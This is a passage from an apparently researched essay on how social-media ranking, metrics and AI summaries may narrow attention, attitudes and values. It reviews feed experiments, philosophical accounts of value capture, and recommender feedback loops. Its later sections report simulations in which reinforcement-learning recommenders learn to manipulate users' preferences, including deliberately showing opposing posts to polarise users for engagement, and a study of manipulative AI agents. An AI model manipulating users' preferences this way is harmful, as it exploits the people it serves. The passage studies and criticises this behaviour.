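Participants whose extension moved hostile posts down the feed afterwards rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). For a separate group, the extension put more hostile posts near the top, and they rated the opposing party 2.48 degrees colder than their own control group did. Both confidence intervals are wide, at 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees respectively. The researchers compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term trend in American attitudes.

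*New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, from Northeastern Global News, describes the study as changing only the order of posts. This is accurate for the people who saw fewer hostile posts. For those who saw more, the researchers inserted about 11 posts a day from other participants' feeds because they had no access to X's full stock of posts. The result for this second group therefore combines the effect of ranking with the effect of extra posts.

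Two degrees is a small change for people who saw 91% fewer hostile posts, but the change took only a week. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects on emotions seem to have faded quickly. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness when asked in the feed, but a survey the day after the experiment ended found no significant difference in emotions. Because that survey came so soon, it can't show how long the warmer feelings lasted.

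Participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. A ranker that rewards engagement may therefore move hostile posts up mainly because they are political. If so, a company could move them down without losing much engagement. Consistent with this, the experiment found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts.

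The experiment shows that ranking order can change how people feel about the other party, which supports the link between attention and judgement. These feelings are attitudes rather than goals or standards, and the experiment provides no evidence about which issues people considered important.

### Why the Meta experiments found no effect

Three earlier experiments on Meta's platforms during the 2020 US election had found no significant effect on political attitudes. One of them, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but over three months there was no significant change in their political knowledge, affective polarisation or how far apart they were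 on the issues.

The other two experiments made narrower changes to Facebook's feed. One reduced posts from sources that shared the user's politics, and Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) gave the result in their title, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. The other removed reshared posts. In a blog post about all three experiments, Cunningham (2023) notes that this did lower people's knowledge of the news, by 0.07 standard deviations.

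These experiments may have found no political effects because they removed features people were already using. Gauthier and colleagues also found no political effects when they turned X's algorithm off, and they would have found almost nothing if they had studied only people who started with the algorithmic feed. Turning the algorithm on or off had no effect on affective polarisation, so the X and Meta results agree on that measure.

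The chronological feed also changed several things at once. People saw more political and untrustworthy content, but on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. If some of these changes make people more hostile and others make them less so, the effects could cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by moving only the posts they expected to polarise people.

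Cunningham adds that the changes were small compared with everything people see. By his account, they amounted to cutting one person's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15%, for an average of six weeks before the survey. That person's friends and family still had their usual feeds, and Facebook had already reduced partisan content on the platform. He roughly estimates that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments would detect. But he doubts that social media is the main cause of US polarisation, which had been rising for two decades before these platforms existed.

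Statistical precision is also part of the explanation. The Meta experiments ruled out effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, but not smaller ones. Stray and colleagues have since found an effect of about that size. They tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 people. Two only changed the order of posts and comments, for example by raising those that showed compassion or reasoning. The others added or replaced posts.

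Across the five rankers, affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Taken alone, this is weak evidence because the researchers tested ten outcomes. With ten independent tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual significance threshold even if nothing has changed. But the estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction and are consistent with Piccardi and colleagues' findings. The true effect on a whole platform could be larger, because the extension worked only on computers and most people use social media on their phones.

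One of the five rankers filled up to 15% of each person's feed with posts from 95 credible news sources, chosen to match that person's interests. This ranker reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, more than any of the others. However, its users reported worse experiences on the platforms and scored no better on questions about the news.

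## How narrowed attention could narrow goals and standards

In one experiment, turning on X's algorithmic feed shifted users' political priorities, but the results couldn't show whether users had come to care about fewer issues. The main reasons to expect narrowing come from philosophical arguments that people adopt simplified versions of what they value, and that explicit criteria stop people from noticing whatever the criteria leave out. Experiments support parts of both arguments, but mostly for single decisions made within minutes.

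### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a European holiday that a relative of his planned with two old friends. She was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. Her friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but they had a clear number for steps and no similar measure for an evening with a friend.

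He calls this value capture, and it happens when three conditions hold:

1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. The person's surroundings present an explicit version of one of those values, which is usually simplified, standardised or numerical.
3. That version, without any modification, comes to dominate the person's reasoning in that area of life.

The third condition excludes a lot of ordinary influence. Nguyen learned to appreciate jazz from a friend and then developed his own taste in it, so this wasn't value capture even though the value came from someone else.

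Groups can also be captured. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's example of the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published the ranking with a long report explaining that quality of life has many dimensions and that the ranking grossly oversimplified it. The ranking was in effect a summary of the report, and it took the report's place despite the committee's warning. Most people ignored the report, and governments became very keen to move up the ranking, although a higher place brought no concrete reward.

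Nguyen accepts some uses of metrics. Someone who wants to feel better in their body may aim for a daily number of steps because "feeling better" is hard to act on. If they stop after a few months to ask whether the steps have helped, and change the target if not, they are still pursuing the richer aim. The same is true of a future immigration lawyer who considers a law school's rank but would accept a lower-ranked school that teaches activism better. To identify value capture, we would therefore need to know whether someone still checks a ranking against anything else, not just how often they consult it. Nguyen suspects that many cases start as harmless proxies. He has heard people say that they bought a Fitbit for their health and found years later that they had forgotten about that larger goal.

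In a less obvious form, which Nguyen calls application capture, people still describe their values the same way but apply them differently. An academic may sincerely say that she values truth and understanding, yet judge each of her articles by its citations. A shopper may still say that durability matters in a vacuum cleaner but come to judge durability by the star rating.

Nguyen suggests that people may favor a crude criterion over a richer one in their own reasoning partly because they tend to trust what they can process easily, and numbers are very familiar. A number is also easier to defend to others. An applicant can justify choosing the higher-ranked school in one sentence, but may struggle to explain why another school felt right. Simple goals are also pleasant. Nguyen compares them to the goals in games, where players know exactly what to do and how well they are doing.

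He lists three possible harms. People may lose detailed control over their own values, although he is undecided about this argument. Very explicit values may be too crude to include everything people care about. Values that an institution designed for large-scale use are unlikely to suit a particular person. He concentrates on the last harm and illustrates it with his own rock climbing. He was miserable when he tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale, but he enjoyed climbing again once he started looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them with as much control as possible. He could make this change because he paid attention to how he felt. Someone who adopts the scale and ignores their own feelings won't discover that it suits them badly.

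Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong. He treats it as a trade-off, in which people gain clarity and lose fit.

### How explicit criteria could harden

Nguyen's second possible harm leads to a further idea, value collapse, in which explicit criteria keep attention off whatever they leave out, so that people lose the ability to revise their values. Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, has developed this idea into an argument about AI. It can be set out in six steps:

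1. What people value directs their attention. Someone who values health notices food and exercise.
2. An explicit criterion draws a sharper boundary around what deserves attention. Once a school measures learning by grades, teachers and students know what counts and also what doesn't.
3. People notice less of what lies outside the boundary, including things that they would value if they saw them.
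4. A first attempt to state what one values is nearly always incomplete. People improve it by noticing and correcting its mistakes, which the philosopher William Wimsatt calls error metabolism.
5. The mistakes in a criterion tend to lie outside its boundary, where people no longer look, so error metabolism weakens.
6. The criterion hardens, and the values it omits gradually lose their influence on what people do.

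Ammann thinks AI will strengthen this process by applying criteria more thoroughly and in more areas of life. Her first example is software that screens job applications. It looks for whatever the firm has already written down and ignores anything else of interest. A person reading the same applications might learn something, such as a better sign of a suitable candidate or a different role the firm should fill. The software is better than a person both at finding applicants who fit the criteria and at passing over the rest.

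In her second example, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant relies on a fixed set of values it assumes he has, or tries to make him more predictable, he is less likely to find an activity that would teach him to value something new.

The second example depends heavily on how the assistant works. An assistant that knew nothing about George might suggest twenty hobbies, including several he had never heard of. His friends would probably suggest their own hobbies. The assistant narrows his options only if it fits its suggestions closely to his past and he would otherwise have looked further.

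Ammann's claims are more cautious than the six steps may make them sound. She says that explicit criteria tend to narrow attention in practice, but that people could state their criteria explicitly and strengthen error metabolism in some other way. She also thinks machines might help people develop their values, although she considers the risk more pressing at present.

### An employer who reads only the top tenth

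To see how the fifth step could work, suppose 200 people apply to answer a water company's helpline. Software combines the company's two stated criteria, experience and exam grades, into a score and passes on the 20 highest-scoring files. The ability to calm an angry caller also matters, but nobody at the company has thought to write it down.

Suppose 40 of the 200 applicants have this ability, their covering letters show it, and it is unrelated to the score. We would then expect 4 of the top 20 to have it, and 36 of the other 180.

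| Type of applicant | Files seen when reading all 200 | Files seen when reading the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| High score, calms callers | 4 | 4 |
| High score, doesn't calm callers | 16 | 16 |
| Low score, calms callers | 36 | 0 |
| Low score, doesn't calm callers | 144 | 0 |

The 36 people with low scores who can calm callers are counterexamples to the company's belief that experience and grades are enough. A manager who reads every file isn't looking for this ability and may notice it in only six of their 36 letters, but each of those six is a chance for the company to realise that its criteria are missing something. The company gets no such chance if the manager reads only the top 20 files, because none of these people are in the top 20.

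The shortlist also contains 16 counterexamples of another kind, people who score well but can't calm callers. But nobody will find it odd that a letter doesn't mention angry callers, so the company will probably discover the problem only after hiring. If it hires two of the 20 without considering whether they can calm callers, there is a 63% chance that neither can (16/20 × 15/19). The manager would then have no new recruit who handles angry callers well for comparison, and might conclude that such calls always go badly.

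The comparison assumes the manager reads all 200 files, but the manager may have time for only 20. A random 20 would include, on average, between three and four low-scoring people who can calm callers, but the group would have less experience and worse grades than the software's picks. If the manager instead sorted the files by grades and experience and read from the top, the result would be the same as with the software. So the problem comes from applying the criteria before anyone reads the files. Employers did this long before AI, but software makes it cheaper and more thorough.

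In this example, the manager could also easily reduce the problem by reading ten of the rejected files at random. There would be about a 90% chance that at least one came from a person who can calm callers, though the manager would still have to notice that ability.

The company also sees how well people do the job only if it hires them. Experiments suggest that such one-sided feedback can make a mistake last a long time. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call this a learning trap, a false belief that people keep even after extensive experience. Their participants decided whether to approach cartoon bees that differed in features such as legs and wings. They lost points for approaching bees with one particular combination of two features and earned points for approaching any others. When participants saw the outcome only for bees they approached, fewer than a quarter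 learned the correct rule. Most settled on a simpler rule based on one feature, so they avoided some bees that would have earned them points. When participants saw the outcome for every bee, most learned the correct rule.

*The role of attentional processes* reports two similar experiments with 324 participants, in which an eye tracker recorded what people looked at. In the first, many people again based their decisions on a single feature and missed rewards as a result.

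These experiments support the claim that narrow attention can leave mistakes uncorrected. But the participants' goal of getting points didn't change, only their belief about bees was wrong. Similarly, the employer wants a good helpline throughout, but it uses a poor standard because it has a false belief about who would provide one.

Whether the mistake lasts depends partly on what else the employer monitors. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) models people who ignore information that seems irrelevant according to their own mistaken theory. Their errors persist unless the data they consider relevant show that something is wrong. If the water company counts only calls per hour, it may never find out that it is hiring the wrong people for its helpline, but it may well find out if it also counts complaints.

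### Which criterion a summary applies

Most of Nguyen's examples involve a score, but a five-sentence summary of reviews isn't a score. To apply either argument to summaries, we need to identify what replaces the explicit criterion. The two main possibilities would narrow people in different ways.

The first is the user's own instruction. A shopper might ask an assistant to summarise reviews of vacuum cleaners "for noise and weight". The summary will follow these explicit criteria, so the shopper learns nothing about spare parts and will probably ask about noise and weight again next time. The employer's case is similar, except that the shopper wrote the criteria for a single question and can easily change them. Such instructions could keep each person's standards fixed without making people more alike, because someone else may ask only about repairs.

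The second is the model's general standard of what matters, which applies when the shopper only asks for a summary. It is much the same for everyone, so Nguyen's worry about scale applies here. He borrows the economist F. A. Hayek's point that central decision-makers can serve only the average person, not each particular one. A summary that suits the average buyer may leave out what matters to a person who keeps appliances for twenty years. If many people got their idea of a good vacuum cleaner from such summaries, their standards would become more alike.

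But a general summary can also broaden someone's standards by mentioning a criterion they had never considered. Someone who asks for a summary without giving instructions is therefore more likely to see unfamiliar criteria than someone who gives precise instructions, but the criteria they see are less likely to suit them.

An unstated criterion also fits poorly with Nguyen's strict definition of value capture, which requires an explicit version of a value for the person to adopt. Readers of the summary aren't told that noise and weight are what matter in a vacuum cleaner. They might infer this after seeing many similar summaries, but that would be agenda-setting, which doesn't require anything as appealing as a score. Value capture seems more likely where an AI product shows a score, such as a percentage match for a job, a film or a flat. A summary with a star rating beside it falls between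 these two cases.

### Should ultimate values change at all?

One premise of the argument about value collapse is that people should be able to revise their values. One could object that this is true only of instrumental values, which are means to something else. If someone's ultimate value is that other people should not suffer, they have no reason to want to lose it. They may change their minds about which policies reduce suffering, but those policies are only means. On this view, a system that kept ultimate values from changing would benefit people.

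The objection is right that changing one's values isn't always good. A recovering gambler may want a filter that hides betting adverts so that the desire to gamble doesn't return. If the filter keeps the gambler's current values stable, that is a reason to use it.

However, most of the criteria that become fixed in these examples are means to an end. The water company wants a helpline that works, and a shopper wants a machine they will be happy with. If their criteria can't improve, the ultimate aim suffers, whatever it is. And few people could write down their ultimate values accurately. Nguyen once thought that exercise was basically about burning calories on a treadmill. He later came to value calm in long-distance running and puzzle-solving in climbing. Whether his values changed or he discovered what he had wanted all along, he had to try things that his first description of exercise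 left out.

### When is it wise to specialise?

A second objection is that narrow attention is often sensible. Nobody can consider everything, and a surgeon can ignore the decor of the operating theatre without undergoing value collapse. *Examining the Relationship Between Selective Attention and the Formation of Learning Traps* notes that researchers often consider selective attention an efficient way to balance exploring new options against using familiar ones, though it can also lead to a trap.

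Nguyen accepts much of this. He thinks large groups need simple, shared targets for problems such as climate change and vaccination, and that the benefits of these targets can outweigh their poor fit with any one person. He recommends what he calls value federalism, in which people pursue some values on a large scale, some in small communities and some alone. He objects when the large-scale values take over the rest, for example when people apply one standard measure of fitness to everyone.

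How narrow someone's attention is matters less than whether they would notice if it became too narrow. The psychologist Vladimir Sloutsky studied this with a task in which some features didn't matter at first but became important later. In Neuroscience News' *Young Kids Avoid One Learning Trap That Often Snares Adults*, he explains that adults had stopped paying attention to those features and missed the change. Children of four and five can't yet focus their attention as adults do, so they spread it more widely and noticed the change. Adults can also spread their attention widely, but they often focus because it is more efficient, and in this task focusing worked well until the important features changed.

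Other people often help us notice such changes. An employer may see a rival succeed with staff it would have rejected, or a new manager may ask why the helpline cares so much about exam grades. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues use their model to explain why a fresh perspective like this is valuable. This help would be weaker if the rival used the same screening software with similar criteria, since neither firm would hire the people who could show the other its mistake. How often this happens is an empirical question, so we can't answer it with the philosophical argument.

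### Experiments on numbers and attention

The best direct evidence that presentation changes people's criteria comes from *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios et al., 2024), which reports 21 preregistered experiments with over 23,000 participants. Participants chose between two options, each better on a different feature. The researchers showed one feature as a number and the other as words, symbols or a bar, and varied which was which. In all 20 experiments that tested for the effect, people chose an option more often when its advantage was shown as a number.

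In one experiment, 2,000 people imagined that they were managers choosing which of two software engineers to promote. One engineer was more likely to advance in the company and the other was more likely to stay. Participants also saw what each verbal description meant as a number, such as "almost certain" for 95%, so everyone had the same facts. The results were as follows:

| What participants saw as numbers | Share who chose the engineer more likely to advance |
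|---|---|
| Neither feature | 32.7% |
| Both features | 27.9% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

Participants' choices didn't differ significantly between the two versions that used the same format for both features. Choices shifted only when one feature had a number and the other didn't. A shop page has the same imbalance if it gives the price and star rating as numbers but mentions repairs only in words.

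In another experiment, participants hired one of two real people and earned real money for every trivia question that person had answered correctly. They saw each candidate's scores in a maths game and in a game about angles. When the maths score was shown as a number and the angles score as a bar, 66.5% chose the candidate who was better at maths. When the formats were swapped, 54.5% did. Maths scores predicted trivia performance better, so people who saw the angles score as a number earned 6% less. Both groups presumably had the same goal, but the format changed which evidence they relied on.

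Chang and colleagues also tested whether people consider a feature more important when it is given as a number. For a choice between restaurants, 72.4% said cost was more important than travel time when cost was a number, and 76.4% said so when travel time was. The difference wasn't significant, and if numbers made a feature seem more important, the first percentage would have been higher. Yet in a separate experiment with the same restaurants, the format changed people's choices by about 26 percentage points. This resembles application capture, because choices changed without a significant change in stated priorities.

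This falls short of full value capture, because each person made only one choice and nothing suggests that the number went on to dominate their later thinking about restaurants. The researchers attribute the effect to numbers being easier to compare. Consistent with this, the effect was weaker when the numbers were awkward, such as 23 out of 92 instead of 25 out of 100. If ease of comparison is the cause, the effect may disappear as soon as the person sees the same information in a better format.

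Words can also direct attention without adding any facts. John Conlon, an economist at Stanford University, found that information about one attribute of a product greatly increased attention to that attribute and distracted people from the others, even when the information was plainly redundant. The information also raised demand for the product on average. Even people who learned they had been too optimistic about an attribute wanted the product more, apparently because they had been neglecting that attribute. An AI summary above a list of reviews is largely redundant for anyone who also reads the reviews, but Conlon's result suggests that it could still affect which attributes they think about.

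An algorithm can have a similar effect by supplying information about only one of several aims. In Green and Chen's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), 2,140 members of the public made simulated government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. This decision has to balance the risk that the defendant will commit a crime or miss the trial against other aims, such as the defendant's liberty. When participants saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk, they gave risk more weight. According to GovTech, a news site about technology in government, the shift also made decisions more unequal between Black and white defendants, and participants didn't seem to realise that their thinking had changed.

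Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to the claim about standards. The algorithm made people's estimates of risk more accurate, and it also changed how much weight they gave risk relative to everything else. If it had also given an equally clear estimate of how much detention would harm the defendant, the balance might have shifted back.

### Evidence from courts, child welfare offices and law schools

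Professionals with experience and colleagues may react differently from members of the public in an online experiment. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions. Risk scores can still change people's priorities, as Green and Chen found, but the review's conclusion suggests that the change is much smaller when a judge has a whole case to consider.

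Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range risk scores but considered extreme ones. They evidently didn't adopt the score as their own standard, at least for ordinary cases. In Nguyen's terms, this looks more like controlled use of a proxy than value capture.

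The strongest field evidence for changed goals comes from the *US News & World Report* law school rankings, which don't involve AI. Nguyen relies on a study of these rankings, *Engines of Anxiety*, by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the rankings existed, students often chose a school by reading about its mission, visiting it and talking to people. Schools had different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or serving a local community, so the choice led students to think about what they wanted from a legal career. After the rankings appeared, online discussions between prospective students showed that the rankings dominated most students' choices. Many schools also abandoned their distinctive missions, because donations and applications fell when a school dropped in the rankings.

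The schools may not have changed their values, since they were under financial pressure to do well in the rankings. Students had a similar reason to care, because employers look at the rankings too, but Espeland and Sauder found that most students seemed to care about rank directly. This is hard to establish from online posts, and students who discuss applications online may be unusually interested in rankings. The study also had no comparable group of students from the same period who lacked rankings. But it covers choices that shape a career, which an experiment lasting a few minutes cannot do.

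Unlike most AI summaries, the ranking also gave every school one public position. Applicants, schools and employers could all see it, so each group had a reason to care about it because the others did. A private summary of vacuum cleaner reviews doesn't create this pressure, but an AI system that gave every job applicant or school a public score might.

### What recent studies of AI help have measured

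No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure whether AI help changes the criteria people later use without it, but several experiments from those years measure something close.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) asked people to rate options, some good for them and some harmful, before and after a conversation with an AI agent. Some agents were manipulative, but participants rated them about as sound and informative as the others. The experiment compared people's views of particular options and didn't test whether they would judge the next set by different criteria. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) also measured choices, which people made when an AI had supposedly predicted them.

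*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment on reading tasks in which 85 people first worked with AI and 83 worked without it. Everyone then worked alone, a step that any study of lasting change would need. On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 76% on average, compared with 89% for the others, and they skipped more problems. These results concern ability and persistence, and someone may give up on a problem sooner but still have the same idea of a good answer. The test took place in the same session, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

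None of these experiments measured a lasting change in anyone's goals. A simple survey might miss such a change, because people in application capture still describe their values as they did before. To detect it, researchers would have to watch what people choose and which information they ask for.

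## When a system learns from choices it has shaped

A feed's influence can grow through a feedback loop. The feed shows a selection, the user chooses from it, the software treats the choice as evidence of what the user wants, and the next selection contains more of the same. After many rounds, the user's choices partly reflect what the software offered earlier.

The software's estimate of what a user wants can become too narrow even though the user hasn't changed. The software can also change what the user wants, which is called a preference shift. The company's records can look the same in both cases.

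### Three rounds of a simple loop

Suppose a video app shows someone 100 videos a day. This person clicks on 50% of the cooking videos they see, 30% of the cycling videos and 20% of the history videos. The app starts with an accurate profile and shows the topics in those proportions. After each day, it sets a topic's share of the next feed to that topic's share of the clicks:

next share = (share shown × chance of a click) ÷ (sum of that product over all topics)

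On the first day, the person clicks on 25 cooking videos (50% of 50), 9 cycling videos and 4 history videos, or 38 in all. Cooking's share of the next feed is therefore 25 ÷ 38, or 65.8%. The table shows the average results for three rounds, in the order cooking, cycling, history.

| Round | Videos shown | Clicks | New profile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 25 / 9 / 4 | 65.8 / 23.7 / 10.5 |
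| 2 | 65.8 / 23.7 / 10.5 | 32.9 / 7.1 / 2.1 | 78.1 / 16.9 / 5.0 |
| 3 | 78.1 / 16.9 / 5.0 | 39.1 / 5.1 / 1.0 | 86.6 / 11.2 / 2.2 |

The person's interests have not changed. Cooking gets more clicks partly because the app shows more of it, and the profile narrows because the rule does not account for this. Clicks also rise from 38 a day to 42 and then 45, so a company that judges the app by clicks would see an improvement.

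A better rule would divide the clicks on each topic by the number of videos shown on that topic, which gives 50%, 30% and 20% in every round. But a narrow feed provides little data on the neglected topics. In the third round, the app shows only five history videos, and there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that the person clicks on none of them. If the app then drops history altogether, it collects no more data that could correct the mistake. Similarly, people in the learning-trap experiments who kept avoiding harmless bees couldn't find out that the bees were harmless.

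Now suppose the person's interests also change, moving a tenth of the way each day towards the mix they have just seen. The rate is invented. After three rounds, their interests are 54%, 28% and 18%, a little narrower than before. The app's profile of them is 87%, 11% and 2%, which greatly exaggerates the change. To the nearest percentage point, the profile would be the same if their interests hadn't changed at all.

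Real recommenders don't always narrow like this. Researchers often test them with sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate users. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such audits of YouTube. One used 100,000 accounts and concluded that the algorithm directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos. Another found that an account's extremist history quickly stopped affecting its recommendations once it switched to moderate videos. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) describes a study in which recommendations moved from politics towards ordinary entertainment. Researchers can use sock puppets to see how a system responds to a profile, but not whether it changes users' preferences, because sock puppets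 have none.

### Why a long-term reward can favour predictable users

Some recommenders are designed only to get the next click. Others use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions brings the highest total reward. The horizon is how far ahead it counts that reward. With a long horizon, a recommendation that loses a click today can still increase the total reward if it changes what the user clicks on later. The system can therefore learn to change users' preferences without its designers intending it, as long as they reward long-term engagement and the feed can influence those preferences.

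Some users bring more engagement than others, perhaps because there are more videos about their favourite subject, their tastes are strong, or their choices are easier to predict. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used simulated users to test how a recommender would respond to such differences. They represented preferences as directions on a circle and made users' choices less random when their preferences were near either of two points on it. All the users started with roughly the same preferences.

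The researchers measured engagement in three ways: by users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The researchers called changes under random recommendations "natural" shifts, because people's tastes also change without a recommender.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
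|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but the same choices scored slightly below zero when measured by the users' initial preferences. It had moved most users to one region of the circle. The recommender that considered only the next step moved them in the same direction, though less far, so a system can shift preferences without planning ahead.

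The penalty kept users closer to both reference points. This result was partly built in, because the penalised recommender's reward included the last two columns. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalised long-term version, which is more than the "slight" loss the researchers describe. In a second test, they trained the recommenders on a model of users learned from past choices, and the loss was 14%. A real company would have to work from such a model, because it can't observe preferences directly.

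Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would have something to gain. Their simulated users also tended to adopt more "convenient" preferences, ones they expected the feed to satisfy. The result therefore shows that software can find and exploit this tendency, but it doesn't measure how strong the tendency is in people. In the simulation, "preferences" are whatever determines the next choice, so they are closer to a taste in videos than to a goal in life. Even random recommendations shifted users' preferences somewhat, so "natural" preferences also change.

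### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a version of the same problem that looks more deliberate. User tampering is when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions through its suggestions as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement. Tampering is *learnable* if the recommender can influence the user's preferences and would gain reward by doing so. The recommender *exploits* it only if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

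Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that suggests 30 political posts from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Their "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Citing research on polarisation, they assumed that posts from the opposing side make users more likely to click on posts from their own.

The software learned a three-phase strategy. For left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked on. It then switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped.

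A simplified example shows how a recommender can get more clicks overall by first showing posts the user is less likely to click. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing post, and seeing ten of them raises the chance of a click on a left-wing post from 40% to 60%. Over 30 recommendations, starting with those ten gives 13 expected clicks (10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.6), while recommending only left-wing posts gives 12 (30 × 0.4). Over 20 recommendations, starting with the right-wing posts gives 7 expected clicks and recommending only left-wing posts gives 8, so the first strategy is better only over the longer run.

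The software didn't tamper with centrist users, because doing so could not increase its reward. Tampering wasn't necessary for high engagement, either. A simple rule got a similar reward by recommending sources at random for a third of the session and then choosing whichever had done best. But the software learned the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

This result depends on the assumption about polarisation built into the simulated users. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that their model is far simpler than a real platform and gives little indication of how tampering would appear on one. They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so the result can't show whether anyone's goals would change.

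### Which version of a person should a system serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* why telling the system to satisfy a person's current preferences isn't enough to remove the incentive. A reward function assigns a number to how good each action and its outcome are. In their model, a person's reward function can change, and the AI can influence the change.

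In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing one would make him want to see more. The first scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences, so the total becomes positive with the third. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore change his preferences if it plans at least three steps ahead.

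They also prove a more general result for a model in which a person's preferences can change from one set to another but not back. If the person's average long-run satisfaction can be higher after the change than is ever possible without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change.

A short horizon removes this incentive but can create others. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may avoid it because clickbait gradually erodes users' trust in its recommendations.

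Another option is to serve the preferences Bob had when the system first measured them. If he didn't want conspiracy theories then, the system won't steer him toward them. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one, and pull him back if he starts to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It resembles value collapse, because Bob can't revise what he wants. Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

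They compared eight such objectives and found flaws in all of them. Some reward undesirable influence, while others are so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. One cautious objective allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. For Bob, only inaction qualifies. These mathematical results apply to systems that pursue their objective perfectly, and they don't measure how much influence any existing product has.

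### An experiment on a copy of YouTube

Liu and colleagues tested narrowing recommendations on people by building a website that looked like YouTube and filling it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments, participants watched a first video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. For some participants, two recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched and two disagreed, while for others, three agreed and one disagreed. Participants with liberal or conservative views on the issue started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one chosen at random.

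With the slanted recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced ones, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But choosing at random would have moved either group about 12 points towards its own side, because more of those videos were on offer. The change in viewing is therefore no sign that anyone's taste had changed. A recommender that did not account for what it had offered could still record these viewers as more partisan.

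Their opinions on the issue hardly moved, as measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Most effects of the slanted recommendations were not statistically significant. The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives became 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more so. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, so a much larger average effect is unlikely.

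In a fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The sequences that became more extreme had no more effect on opinions than the constant ones. Moderates' opinions did shift depending on which side the videos supported, so the experiment could detect some persuasion.

The four experiments recruited 8,883 people, of whom 6,044 remained in the analyses of the three recommendation experiments. The results are strong evidence against large, rapid polarisation on these two issues, but much weaker evidence about the loop as a whole. Participants watched for about 23 minutes on average, and the recommendations depended on the last video rather than on a profile built over months. The researchers say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible group. They also measured opinions on policy,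 whereas the simulations concern what people want to see next.

### Assistants that remember their users

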